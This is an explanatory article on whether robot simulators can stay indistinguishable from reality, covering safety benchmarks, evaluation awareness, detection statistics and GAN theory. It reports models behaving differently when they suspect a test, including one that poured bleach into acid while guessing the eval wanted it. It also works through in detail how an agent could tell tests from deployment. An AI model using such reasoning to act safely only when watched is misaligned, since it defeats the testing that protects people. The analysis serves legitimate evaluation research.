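# Whether simulators can stay indistinguishable from reality as embodied AI agents grow more capable

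## What the question is and why testers ask it

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives through sensors and acts through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. Before developers use a policy near people, they often test it in a simulator, which is any system that returns artificial observations in response to the agent's actions. The test is most informative when the agent cannot tell the simulator from reality. Simulators are getting more convincing, but agents may also be getting better at detecting them, and researchers do not yet know which will improve faster.

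*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a safety benchmark for robot-controlling models, places a robot arm in eleven scenes in a physics simulator. The arm is directed by a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input. In one scene, the instruction to the household robot is to light a candle because guests are coming, but a cotton curtain hangs a few centimetres above the wick. In another, the robot has to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. In every scene, the instruction is harmless, the hazard lies in the surroundings, and the safe response is to decline and tell a person. Six models attempted each task ten times. They lit the candle in 30 of 60 runs and put the knife in the toy box in 35 of 60, counting the runs in which a model first declined and then gave way to an insistent operator.

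Testers want to know what a policy tested under a simulated curtain would do under a real one. They can learn this from the count of 30 only if the policy behaves the same way in both places. If it takes more care when it recognises a simulation, the count is too low. Alt found a hint of this in three of the six models, where runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test were less often unsafe than the rest. If that holds more widely, simulated tests will underestimate unsafe actions in deployment. But this is only a correlation, and a glaring hazard could make a model both suspicious and cautious, without either causing the other.

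None of this requires malice. A policy may have learned from games and staged exercises that breaking things in an artificial setting has no consequences, and so be careless where nothing seems to be at stake. In one of Alt's laboratory runs, a model identified the scene as a simulated evaluation, guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid. Here recognising the test went together with worse behaviour, so testers can't assume that a model that recognises a test will always look safer than it is. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) add, in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, that the problem can arise without desires or real understanding, as long as the AI system behaves as if it adapted to the test.

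Testers use simulators despite these doubts because physical tests can be dangerous and take more labour. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, note that staging hazardous scenes can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people. For hazard tests on a real arm, *HazardArena* (2026) used a soft mannequin as the baby, a power strip with no mains connection and an unlit cigarette, and kept a supervisor within reach of an emergency stop. Physical tests with props like these are themselves partly simulated. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, cite 100 human hours for 2,500 real rollouts of one robot policy, where a rollout is one run of a policy in a real or simulated environment.

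### Three families of simulator

The oldest family of simulators pairs a physics engine with a renderer. The engine tracks every object's position, shape and mass and computes, hundreds of times a second, how the objects move and collide. The renderer draws what the robot's cameras would record. Alt's kitchen belongs to this family, as does SIMPLER, a set of test environments that Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built for two common robot arms in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until replayed commands moved the arm along nearly the same path as in reality, and pasted photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects. A tester can read the exact state of such a world at any moment, which is how Alt scored the simulated runs. But someone has to specify the shape and material of each object,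 and liquids and soft objects remain hard to simulate.

Reconstructed scenes take their appearance from recordings of a real place. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a video of two to five minutes. It fills a virtual space with small coloured, partly transparent discs and adjusts them until they reproduce the video from the camera's positions. This technique, called Gaussian splatting, supplies the images. The software also derives solid surfaces from the discs, which a physics engine uses to calculate contacts. The reconstruction typically takes under half an hour on one consumer graphics card. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extends the idea to soft objects. It reconstructs the workspace from a phone scan and bases each soft object's physical model on the behaviour of the real one. Both systems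 still calculate motion from equations.

A generative world model replaces the engine with a learned simulator, usually a video model, that predicts the next observations from past observations and the agent's actions. In the loop Ma and colleagues describe, the test begins with a real image of a scene. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next stretch of video, and the policy receives that video in place of its camera feed and chooses again, until the task ends. Each prediction rests on earlier ones, so errors can build up. World models are attractive because they can generate varied scenes. Choromanski and colleagues adapted Google's video model Veo 2 to robot commands and used an image editor to add hazards to ordinary tabletop scenes. In one edited scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a human hand. In another, the robot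 closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team then rebuilt these scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour. This confirmed the examples they rebuilt but did not show how many hazards the generated scenes missed.

Testers can also generate scenes of places where robots have hardly worked. *RoboWorld* (2026) tests policies in synthetic versions of an aircraft cabin, a nuclear facility and six other settings where large-scale trials are infeasible. Policy scores in these scenes closely tracked a leaderboard from real robots. That leaderboard does not come from nuclear facilities, so the agreement shows that the policies rank similarly when the scene changes, but not how well they would perform in a real nuclear facility.

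### Predicting scores and being indistinguishable

Fidelity means how closely a simulator matches reality, and the word is ambiguous until one names the measure: appearance, physics, or agreement of policy scores. Robotics researchers mostly care about the last. They run a set of policies in both worlds and compare the success rates. The usual statistic is the Pearson correlation *r*, which equals 1 when simulated success rises in a straight line with real success. Li and colleagues added a measure of ranking mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For policies *i* and *j* with real success rates *R_i* and *R_j*, and simulated rates *S_i* and *S_j*:

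violation(*i*, *j*) = |*R_i* − *R_j*| if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = the average over all policies *i* of the largest violation(*i*, *j*)

A perfect ranking gives 0. Swapping two policies that succeed 80% and 78% of the time in reality counts for only 0.02, while swapping two that succeed 80% and 30% of the time counts for 0.50.

Only success rates enter these formulas. A simulator with crayon graphics could in principle score perfectly.

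Indistinguishability is a stricter property. A simulator is indistinguishable from reality for a given observer if that observer, with a given amount of time and computing power, does no better than chance at telling the two apart. The observer's discrimination ability is how well it can tell them apart, and a tell is any difference from which an agent could infer whether it is in a simulation or in reality. Indistinguishability therefore depends on the observer as well as the simulator. A person who glances at a simulated scene for a second might not be able to tell it from reality, while software that examines every frame for an hour might.

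A simulator can do well by the first standard and badly by the second. Li and colleagues say they do not need a replica of the real environment, only one "merely realistic enough" for scores to correlate. Their average correlation was 0.924 across three types of task and six policies on one robot. Jain and colleagues briefly train each policy on data from their simulator before the test, so that unfamiliar images do not impair its performance. They report an average correlation of 0.9 with real scores, even though the policies have already seen simulated data. The Veo-based system ranked eight policies well even though it underestimated their absolute success rates and its videos contained visible errors, including an object that appeared from nowhere.

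Simulators that look realistic but predict poorly are just as common. Ma and colleagues compared seven video world models and found that following the robot's actions over a long rollout mattered more for a good evaluator than photorealistic frames. Their four-level scoring scale includes a grade for rollouts that look stable but end with the wrong outcome. *Dream.exe* (2026), which tests whether a robot could execute the motions in generated videos, reports a similar mismatch. The model that best followed the task descriptions reached only 3.3% success on the benchmark's first level.

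For example, a world model can show an object rising with a gripper that closed on nothing. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces the inflated success rates of earlier world models to false successes like this, which raise the scores of weak policies most. Its own model cut the average error in predicted success from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. These errors were measured against another simulator, so the improvement may not carry over to real robots.

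If no observer could tell simulation from reality better than chance, success rates in the two would also have to match, because comparing success rates is one way to tell them apart. Short of that limit, meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting the other. This matters for safety testing because a correlation describes only the policies used to measure it. Li and colleagues found that one policy never succeeded with the simulated arm in its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time after they adjusted the colours. Even a policy with no concept of a test can therefore behave differently because of a small difference in appearance. By 2025, Jain and colleagues were reporting that SIMPLER no longer correlated strongly with reality for recent general-purpose policies. A new policy that responds to a sign of simulation that earlier policies ignored could break the correlation again,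 and this could not be predicted from the correlation measured on those earlier policies.

### Recognising a test and recognising reality

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures it in two ways. The unprompted measure is how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answers. The prompted measure is how well the model can separate test material from real material when asked. The second can be high while the first is low, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it could not recognize one.

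Deployment awareness is an agent's recognition that it is not being tested and that its actions are real. It comes from observations that hardly ever occur in tests, whereas evaluation awareness comes from observations that hardly ever occur in deployment. An agent can have one without the other, and it may normally be uncertain whether it is in a test or in deployment.

The difference matters because even occasional deployment awareness can make tests miss important behaviour. Suppose a policy recognises one simulated kitchen in a hundred as a simulation. The other ninety-nine tests are still informative. Now suppose it recognises one real kitchen in a hundred as certainly real, because of something no simulated kitchen ever contained. The tests then include no example of how the policy behaves when it has that certainty, and running more tests of the same sort does not supply one. If the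 certainty tends to come in the kitchens where most is at stake, the tests may miss the behaviour that testers most wanted to know about. The builder of a simulator therefore has to reproduce what reality contains as well as avoid adding anything it lacks.

### The two claims

The pessimistic claim is that one tell suffices and smarter agents find more of them. *The Argument*, an undated online essay from a research group that lists the paper by Kovařík and colleagues among its publications, puts it as an asymmetry: the evaluator must get every detail right, and the AI needs a single mistake. It offers a reason to think the asymmetry will last. Checking one candidate inconsistency is plausibly easier than constructing a scenario that is consistent in every respect at once. The essay calls this a conjecture and says what would refute it, namely a generator that fools the best available discriminators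 on realistic, complex tasks at reasonable cost. (A generator produces imitations, and a discriminator tries to tell them from originals.)

The optimistic claim is that the differences between simulation and reality will become too small for any agent to use. An agent can't compare the two worlds side by side; it has only one stream of noisy sensor readings and a task to finish. A difference that is smaller than the noise, or that would take longer to establish than the task lasts, may not change what the agent does. The most encouraging evidence so far comes from text. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that tests built on real, de-identified conversations produce rates of evaluation awareness close to those in ordinary use. Robots are a harder case because a conversation can be copied exactly up to the point where the model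 answers, whereas a robot's first movement changes everything its cameras record afterwards, and the simulator has to generate those recordings.

Both sides agree that simulators have flaws today. They disagree about whether simulators will improve as fast as agents get better at detecting simulation. Kovařík and colleagues point out that more capable AI will help to build realistic tests but will also get better at telling tests from reality. Depending on how the difficulty of each task grows, they say, building informative tests might become "simple, prohibitively difficult, or something between". If a strategic system can always tell a test from deployment, and cares only about what happens in deployment, its good conduct in a test is no evidence of good conduct afterwards, though completing a task still proves that it can do it. If it cannot tell, testing has a substantial chance of catching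 a system that would misbehave, and also limits how much a system that goes undetected can do.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Theory can establish how many observations a detector needs to find a difference of a given size, and whether generators or discriminators naturally win when they compete, but only measurements of simulators can show how large the differences are. Experiments with people and purpose-built detectors show what observers can find in generated video when that is their only task. Studies of language models and robot-controlling models show what systems notice while doing other tasks. There are also cases outside the laboratory in which a system had to judge whether it was being tested and acted on that judgement.

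## How little difference it takes to tell two worlds apart

An agent that tries to tell simulation from reality faces a statistical problem. Each world produces experiences according to a probability distribution, and the agent has to guess from one stretch of experience which distribution it came from. The best guess is the world in which that experience is more probable. This guess is right more often when the two distributions overlap less.

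### A single observation

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so 0 means identical and 1 means perfectly separable. If some feature appears in 30% of simulated clips and 10% of real ones, TV is at least 0.20. It may be larger, because another feature or a combination of features might separate the clips better.

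TV limits how accurate any detector can be. Every detector amounts to a list of experiences that it labels as simulated. By the definition of TV, the share of simulated clips on that list can exceed the share of real clips on it by at most TV. If half of all clips are simulated, it follows that

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

Statisticians know this as Le Cam's lemma. A TV of 0.20 allows an accuracy of 60%, and a TV of 0.02 allows 51%.

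Accuracy also depends on how suspicious a detector has to be before it labels a clip as simulated. Researchers therefore often use AUROC, which covers every such threshold at once. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random test case above a random real case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on it:

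AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof comes from work on whether anyone can reliably tell machine-written text from human writing, but it holds for any two distributions, including simulated and real camera feeds. At any threshold, the share of fakes that a detector catches is at most its false-alarm rate plus TV, and never more than 1. Averaging this limit over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula. With a TV of 0.20, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.90 requires a TV of about 0.55. A stricter standard, catching 90% of fakes while flagging at most 1% of real cases, requires a TV of at least 0.89.

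The best detector doesn't always reach the AUROC limit. Two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart have a TV of 0.38. The formula gives a limit of 0.81, but the best detector achieves an AUROC of 0.76.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued from their limit that AI text will become harder to detect as language models improve. The argument also assumes that better models produce text with a smaller TV from human writing. They call this assumption intuitive but very hard to check, and their evidence for it is thin. In one experiment, small neural networks learned an artificial language of three-token sequences, simple enough to calculate TV exactly, and larger networks came closer to the original. In another, the team sorted all tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) into five groups, then compared the sequences of groups in web text with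 those in the output of GPT-2, an early language model. Larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web text. But sorting tokens into five groups discards most of the information that could distinguish two texts, so texts that match by this measure might still differ plainly in their wording. The equivalent assumption for robots, that better simulators reduce TV, needs its own measurements.

### Many observations

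A month later, a second group at the University of Maryland disputed the pessimism about detection. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a detector often gets more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If each post is an independent draw from the same source, the TV between collections of human and bot posts grows with the number of posts and approaches 1, even if the TV between single posts is tiny, as long as it isn't zero.

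The proof works by counting. Call the TV between single samples δ, and take an event whose probability differs by δ between the two sources. Over *n* samples, the gap between the two expected counts grows as *n*δ, while the random variation in the counts grows only as √*n*. The gap overtakes the variation once *n* is somewhat larger than 1/δ². More exactly:

TV between collections of *n* samples ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−*n*δ²/2)

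When δ is 0.10, about 600 samples guarantee a TV of 0.90, and therefore 95% accuracy for the best detector. If δ falls to 0.01, the same guarantee takes about 60,000 samples. Making a simulator's flaw ten times smaller forces an agent to collect a hundred times as many observations, but detection is still possible.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that a simple text classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. If a detector's scores follow bell curves, a second independent passage should raise the AUROC only from 0.73 to about 0.81, so part of the gain may have come from how the team built the pairs and trained on them. Other detectors improved from around 0.50 to 0.90 as the texts grew longer.

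The two theorems are compatible. As the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes, the impossibility result leaves out how many texts the detector has and how long they are. If TV is measured over the whole collection of texts, Sadasivan's limit applies whether the detector has one sample or a thousand. The dispute is about which TV matters in practice, and for an embodied agent that depends on how much it observes. The TV between simulation and reality could be tiny over one second but close to 1 over an hour.

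So a tester relying on Sadasivan's limit needs the whole rollout to be close to reality, not just each frame. To benefit from Chakraborty's result, an agent needs many observations that come from one source and are roughly independent of each other. The observations usually do come from one source, since a rollout takes place in one world from start to finish, but their independence is more doubtful.

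### How weak evidence adds up

The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "dee-prime") makes it easier to track how evidence builds up over time. Suppose a detector gives each second of experience a score, and the scores form one bell curve in simulation and another, equally wide, in reality. Then d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. If seconds are independent, the total d′ after *t* seconds is √*t* times the d′ for one second. The best detector's AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

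A flaw with a d′ of 0.05 per second shifts the score by a twentieth of its normal variation, so it is almost undetectable in any single second. The table compares it with a flaw a tenth as large.

| Time observed | Total d′, original flaw | AUROC | Total d′, flaw cut tenfold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 100 seconds | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 1 hour | 3 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
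| 100 hours | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.98 |

The optimistic claim that a difference smaller than the sensor noise may not matter depends on the test being short. Noise alone gives a simulator little protection, since a shift of a twentieth of the noise becomes plain within an hour. The tenfold improvement works well against a tester whose rollouts last an hour but fails against one whose rollouts last a week.

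All these figures assume that every second brings independent evidence, but camera frames from the same place aren't independent. Suppose a simulator tends to make kitchens slightly too bright. Real kitchens vary in brightness, so a bright one could belong to either world. Watching the same kitchen for another hour lets the agent measure its brightness more precisely, but not determine whether a simulator or a strong lamp is responsible. Even slight variation shared across a kitchen's frames limits what the agent can learn there. If the scores of any two seconds in the same kitchen have a correlation of only 0.01, the total d′ never exceeds 0.5 and AUROC stays at or below 0.64 however long the agent remains, so it has to see other kitchens to learn more.

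If the correlation between observations fades with time, the agent needs longer to tell the two worlds apart, but it still can. If only every tenth second brings new evidence, an hour gives an AUROC of about 0.75, and reaching 0.98 takes ten hours. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to samples that come in groups, such as sentences on one topic, where samples depend on each other within a group but not between groups. In their formula, dependence raises the number of samples needed. Their proof works only if the dependence is weak compared with δ, but detection remains possible with stronger dependence because each group can be treated as a single observation. For a robot, the number of separate scenes it has visited may therefore matter more than the number of frames it has recorded.

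Dependence between frames can also help a detector. Each frame of a video can look perfect while their order is physically impossible, so a sequence may contain evidence of simulation that no single frame does. If a generative world model's errors grow during a rollout, that evidence builds up faster than the square root of time. Only experiments with clips of different lengths can establish which effect is larger.

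### Conclusive tells

An agent can identify a simulation from a single glitch if that glitch never occurs in reality. Suppose such a glitch has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each second of simulation. The probability that a simulated hour passes without it is 0.999 to the power of 3,600, or about 3%, so the agent has about a 97% chance of seeing it within an hour.

This simulator is excellent over a single second, with a TV of 0.001. If it instead had a slight shift in every frame with the same TV per second, the best detector would reach an AUROC of only about 0.54 after an hour, even if the seconds were independent. The glitch is easier to detect because the agent doesn't have to average out noise to see it. If the glitch has probability ε per second, the agent has to wait on the order of 1/ε seconds to see it, while detecting a slight shift of the same TV takes on the order of 1/ε² seconds.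 Reducing the glitch therefore gains less time than reducing the shift by the same factor. Making the glitch ten times rarer cuts the chance of seeing it within an hour to about 30%, but over ten hours the chance is again 97%.

Short rollouts make a simulator much harder to detect. If the agent's memory is reset before each one-minute rollout, about 94% of rollouts show it no sign of the original glitch. But many of the failures that testers worry about develop during long jobs, and testers can't observe a day of unsupervised work in one-minute pieces.

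The absence of a glitch is also evidence, though much weaker. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) works out how many samples it takes to choose between two distributions when one is less likely beforehand. In one example, which has the same form as the glitch, a feature has probability 0 in one world and ε in the other. If the feature can occur only in the less likely world, about 1/ε samples are enough to do substantially better than always guessing the more likely one. The number rises by a factor of log(1/α) if the feature can occur only in the more likely world, where α is the prior probability of the less likely world.

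This asymmetry affects what an agent can conclude about where it is. If an agent spends 99% of its time in simulation, an hour without the glitch raises the probability that it is in the real world from 1% to about 27%, and two hours raise it to about 93%. The agent never becomes certain this way, but a single sighting of a feature that occurs only in reality would give it deployment awareness.

Few tells are strictly conclusive, because real cameras and sensors also fail. If something like the glitch appears in one real second in a million, seeing it multiplies the odds of simulation by 1,000. That would usually be enough to identify a simulation, but an agent with strong reasons to think it was deployed could still attribute the glitch to a faulty camera.

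### Agents that choose what to observe

An embodied agent's actions partly decide what it sees next, whereas a detector watching recorded clips has no control over its evidence. Statisticians have studied both situations. In the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the observer updates the odds after each observation and stops once they favor one hypothesis strongly enough, but cannot change what kind of observation comes next. In *Sequential Design of Experiments* (first published in 1959, reprinted in 1992), Chernoff let the observer choose each experiment based on earlier results, as a doctor does when ordering one blood test after seeing the result of another.

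Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, describe Chernoff's rule in general terms. At each step, the observer finds the hypothesis that currently looks most likely and takes the action that best separates it from the alternatives. The rule is meant to keep down the expected number of observations plus the probability of a wrong answer times the penalty for one. Chernoff showed that as the penalty grows, the ratio of this sum to its lowest possible value approaches one. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended Chernoff's results from finitely many hypotheses to infinitely many, which matters because "I am in a simulation" covers any number of possible simulators.

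An agent can tell two worlds apart faster if it can choose more revealing actions. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary behaviour yields a d′ of 0.05 per second, while another available action yields 0.20. Reaching a total d′ of 3 takes an hour with the first and under four minutes with the second, because the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of d′ per second. A given simulator may not offer such an action, and choice gains nothing if every available action reveals the same amount. Adapting to earlier results can bring a separate gain, and *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) gives a condition that determines its size for two hypotheses. Roughly, if one action is the most revealing in both worlds, the agent could settle on it from the start.

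A simulator that has to fool an active agent must therefore respond correctly to every sequence of actions the agent might take, including sequences its builder never tried. Its TV from reality must be small even for the agent's most revealing behaviour, which may be much harder to achieve than a small TV for typical behaviour. Tests where observers watch finished clips don't measure this. The agent can't probe freely, though, because gathering information takes time from its task and testers can see when it does something the task doesn't call for.

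None of this requires an agent to investigate deliberately. A robot that moves a lot while working may happen upon revealing observations that a stationary one would miss.

### Prior odds and implausible scenes

So far, the only differences have been in how the two worlds look and behave. But an agent can also learn something from the situation it is in. Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of evidence:

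odds of a test after seeing the scene = odds before × (frequency of the scene in tests ÷ frequency in real use)

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in a test or on a real job, and then it sees a scene that is 20 times more common in tests than in real use. The odds that it is in a test are now 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. The probability would be the same if the simulated images were perfect, or if the scene were a real room with real props.

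In a typical run, a flaw with a d′ of 0.05 per second takes about forty minutes of independent observation to shift the odds by a factor of twenty. The agent gets the same amount of evidence as soon as it perceives the scene.

This especially affects hazard tests. Kitchens like Alt's, where the only place to put a knife is a toy box, must exist, but they will appear far more often in safety tests than in ordinary housework. There seem to be no published estimates of the ratio for any robot benchmark. As a hypothetical example, if such scenes made up half of all tests and 2.5% of real jobs, that difference alone would make TV at least 0.475, and the best detector would be right at least 74% of the time.

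Prior odds can also help the tester. If an agent handles 1,000 real jobs for every test, seeing the scene that is 20 times more common in tests raises the probability of a test to only about 2%. This probability is the share of the scene's occurrences that come from tests. Large-scale deployment makes that share small for everyday scenes, but it can remain large for rare and dangerous ones. If a scene appears in a tenth of tests but in only one real job in a million, tests account for about 99% of its occurrences, even with 1,000 real jobs for every test.

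Testers could remove this tell by drawing test scenes as often as they occur in real use. Seeing a scene would then not change the odds that the agent is in a simulation. But a hazard that occurs in one job in 10,000 would turn up on average once in 10,000 tests, and testers simulate hazards mainly to see many of them. As a compromise, they could choose informative scenes that are not extremely rare in practice, or let the hazard arise partway through an ordinary job. The second option only delays the evidence, because the agent will eventually see the hazard and will often have to act after that.

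Pensia and colleagues quote a textbook remark that the effect of the prior "is washed out for large sample sizes". With enough independent observations of a flawed simulator, an agent would recognize it as a simulator whatever odds it started from. Their own results show that the starting odds still matter when observations are limited and one world is much rarer than the other. Many robot tests are short, so the choice of scene could easily affect the agent's conclusion more than anything it sees in the images.

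### What the theory assumes about the agent

The optimal detector in these calculations must know both distributions exactly, because it compares how probable an experience is in simulation with how probable it is in reality. Naghshvar and Javidi explicitly assume that the observer knows the probability of every observation under every hypothesis and every action. A real policy has only its training and later experience to draw on. If nearly all of that experience comes from simulators, the policy may detect that something is unfamiliar without being able to tell whether it has left the simulator or entered an unusual simulated kitchen.

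Even when a glitch occurs only in simulation, an agent needs a lot of experience to learn that seeing it is conclusive. Suppose it has spent ten hours in the real world without seeing the glitch. By a standard rule of thumb, it can be 95% confident only that the glitch's real-world rate is below about one in 12,000 seconds. If the simulator produces the glitch once in 1,000 seconds, the agent can safely conclude from a sighting only that simulation is about 12 times more likely than before. What it has learned about one simulator may also stop being true when the builders release a new version.

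Real agents are not optimal detectors either. Training rewards a policy for completing tasks, so it may discard details that don't help with them, including details that would reveal a simulation. Some policies also remember only the recent past. With a d′ of 0.05 per second, a policy that remembered only the last ten seconds would have an AUROC of about 0.54 however long the test went on. A difference can also exist in the data but take more computing power to find than any practical detector has.

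If the TV between whole rollouts were small for every way the agent could behave, no agent could reliably tell them apart, however capable it was. If TV is large, some detector could succeed, but a particular agent may still fail. Nobody can measure TV directly for anything as complex as a robot's experience, so researchers can only build detectors and test them. If a detector is 60% accurate when real and simulated rollouts are equally likely, TV must be at least 0.20. A detector that does no better than chance proves nothing about TV, because a better one might still succeed.

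## What the theory of generators and discriminators predicts

If a detector catches a simulator, the simulator's builders can fix the flaw that gave it away, and someone can then train a better detector. Computer scientists have studied this kind of contest as a game between a generator and a discriminator, in which each may improve in response to the other. Some theorems guarantee that the discriminator wins and others that the generator does, under different assumptions about how much computing each side can do and what it can learn about the other.

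### The game and its equilibrium

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator turns random numbers *z* into an artificial sample *G*(*z*), such as an image. The discriminator takes a sample *x* and outputs *D*(*x*), its estimate of the probability that *x* is real. Both networks train on one quantity:

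V(*D*, *G*) = average of log *D*(*x*) over real samples + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over generated samples

Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise V, which is high when *D* is close to 1 for real samples and close to 0 for generated ones. It adjusts the generator's parameters to lower V. Each round has one or more steps for the discriminator, then one for the generator. The generator step works backward through the discriminator to calculate how a small change in the generator's output would change the discriminator's output, and uses the result to update the generator.

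For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Let p_data(*x*) be the probability of *x* in reality and p_g(*x*) its probability under the generator. At each *x*, the discriminator should choose the value of *D* that maximises p_data·log *D* + p_g·log(1 − *D*), and that value is

*D**(*x*) = p_data(*x*) / (p_data(*x*) + p_g(*x*))

This is the probability that *x* is real if half of all samples are real. In a toy example, a dropped cup can do only three things.

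| Outcome | Probability in reality | Probability under the generator | *D** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes to rest upright | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Comes to rest on its side | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Sinks into the table | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

An upright cup is no evidence either way, and a cup on its side is only weak evidence that the scene is real. A cup that sinks into the table must come from the generator, so *D** is 0. The total variation distance is only 0.05, so the best discriminator is right 52.5% of the time after one cup. But after 60 cups from the generator, there is a 95% chance that at least one has sunk into the table.

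The generator can repair this by moving the stray 0.05 from the third outcome to the second. *D** is then 1/2 for every cup that can appear, and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the game's only equilibrium. With the best discriminator, V reaches its minimum, −log 4 or about −1.386, only when the generator reproduces reality exactly. Before the repair, V is about −1.350. The gap of 0.036 is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like TV, measures how far apart two distributions are.

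This supports the pessimistic claim that one tell suffices, but only under ideal conditions. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) explains that some discriminator can beat chance as long as the distributions of real and generated images differ at all, and that none can once they match. The equilibrium proof assumes that both sides have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every move by the generator. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that finite networks and finite samples invalidate this ideal analysis, and that real training can cycle or collapse.

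The cups show how this happens. Suppose the generator keeps training while the discriminator stays frozen at the values in the table. A cup on its side has the highest *D*, so the generator learns to produce nothing else. The best discriminator against this new generator gives an upright cup a *D* of 1 and a cup on its side a *D* of 0.33. Now the generator does best by producing only upright cups, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator's output may then lose variety.

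### When the discriminator wins

GAN training often becomes less stable as the discriminator improves. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explained this with geometry. An image with 10,000 pixel values is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. If a generator starts from 100 random numbers, all the images it can produce lie on thin surfaces of at most 100 dimensions in that space. There is evidence that real images also lie on a thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any distance, just as two curves drawn independently on paper may cross but will not run along each other.

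Arjovsky and Bottou proved that under these conditions there is a discriminator with 100% accuracy, even if the two surfaces are so close together that the generated images look excellent. The generator can't learn from this discriminator. It outputs 1 all around the real images and 0 all around the generated ones, so a small change to a generated image doesn't change the output. The closer a discriminator comes to this perfect one, the closer the generator's training signal falls to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen the signal fade early in training and had given the generator a different objective to strengthen it. Arjovsky and Bottou report that training with that objective still becomes unstable as the discriminator improves.

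They also trained a standard image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps. This happened even after 25 passes, when the generated images looked remarkably good. Although the generator had trained against one discriminator throughout, a new one could still learn to tell its images from real ones.

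The theorem applies less directly to a robot's cameras. Sensor noise scatters real images in every direction, so they no longer lie on a thin surface. If a simulator's builders add similar noise to its frames, the real and simulated images overlap and the theorem no longer guarantees a perfect discriminator. Without that added noise, telling them apart remains easy in principle. Digital cameras also round every pixel value, which breaks the theorem's assumption of continuous distributions. Finally, the theorem puts no limit on the size of the perfect discriminator, so it might be too large to build. The experiment is better evidence that detectors can find such flaws in practice, but it used a small image generator from 2017.

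### When the discriminator has limited capacity

Every real discriminator has a limited size, so a generator can fool it without reproducing the full variety of real images. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyzes discriminators with *p* adjustable parameters. Suppose a generator only replays *m* real images picked at random. Any one discriminator's average verdict on these images will differ from its average verdict on all real images by about 1/√*m*. The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows exponentially with *p*, so if *m* is small, some of them will have a much larger gap by chance. But once *m* reaches roughly *p*/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is at most ε for every discriminator of this size. For a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, that takes about 100 million images. Showing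 the discriminator more real images does not help, because its size is the limit.

Arora and colleagues also proved that a generator can win with a mixture of roughly *p*/ε² small networks, and that a single network with about *p*²/ε² parameters can contain the whole mixture. Doubling the discriminator's size therefore quadruples the size of the generator in this proof, though a better design might need fewer parameters. They also note that ordinary training may not find a winning generator even when one exists.

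A generator that replays stored clips will eventually repeat itself, a weakness these theorems leave out because they concern verdicts on one sample at a time. If it draws at random from a library of a million clips, there is an even chance of a repeat after about 1,200 draws, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in small groups. An agent that remembers earlier tests could therefore notice repeats that a much larger network without memory would miss.

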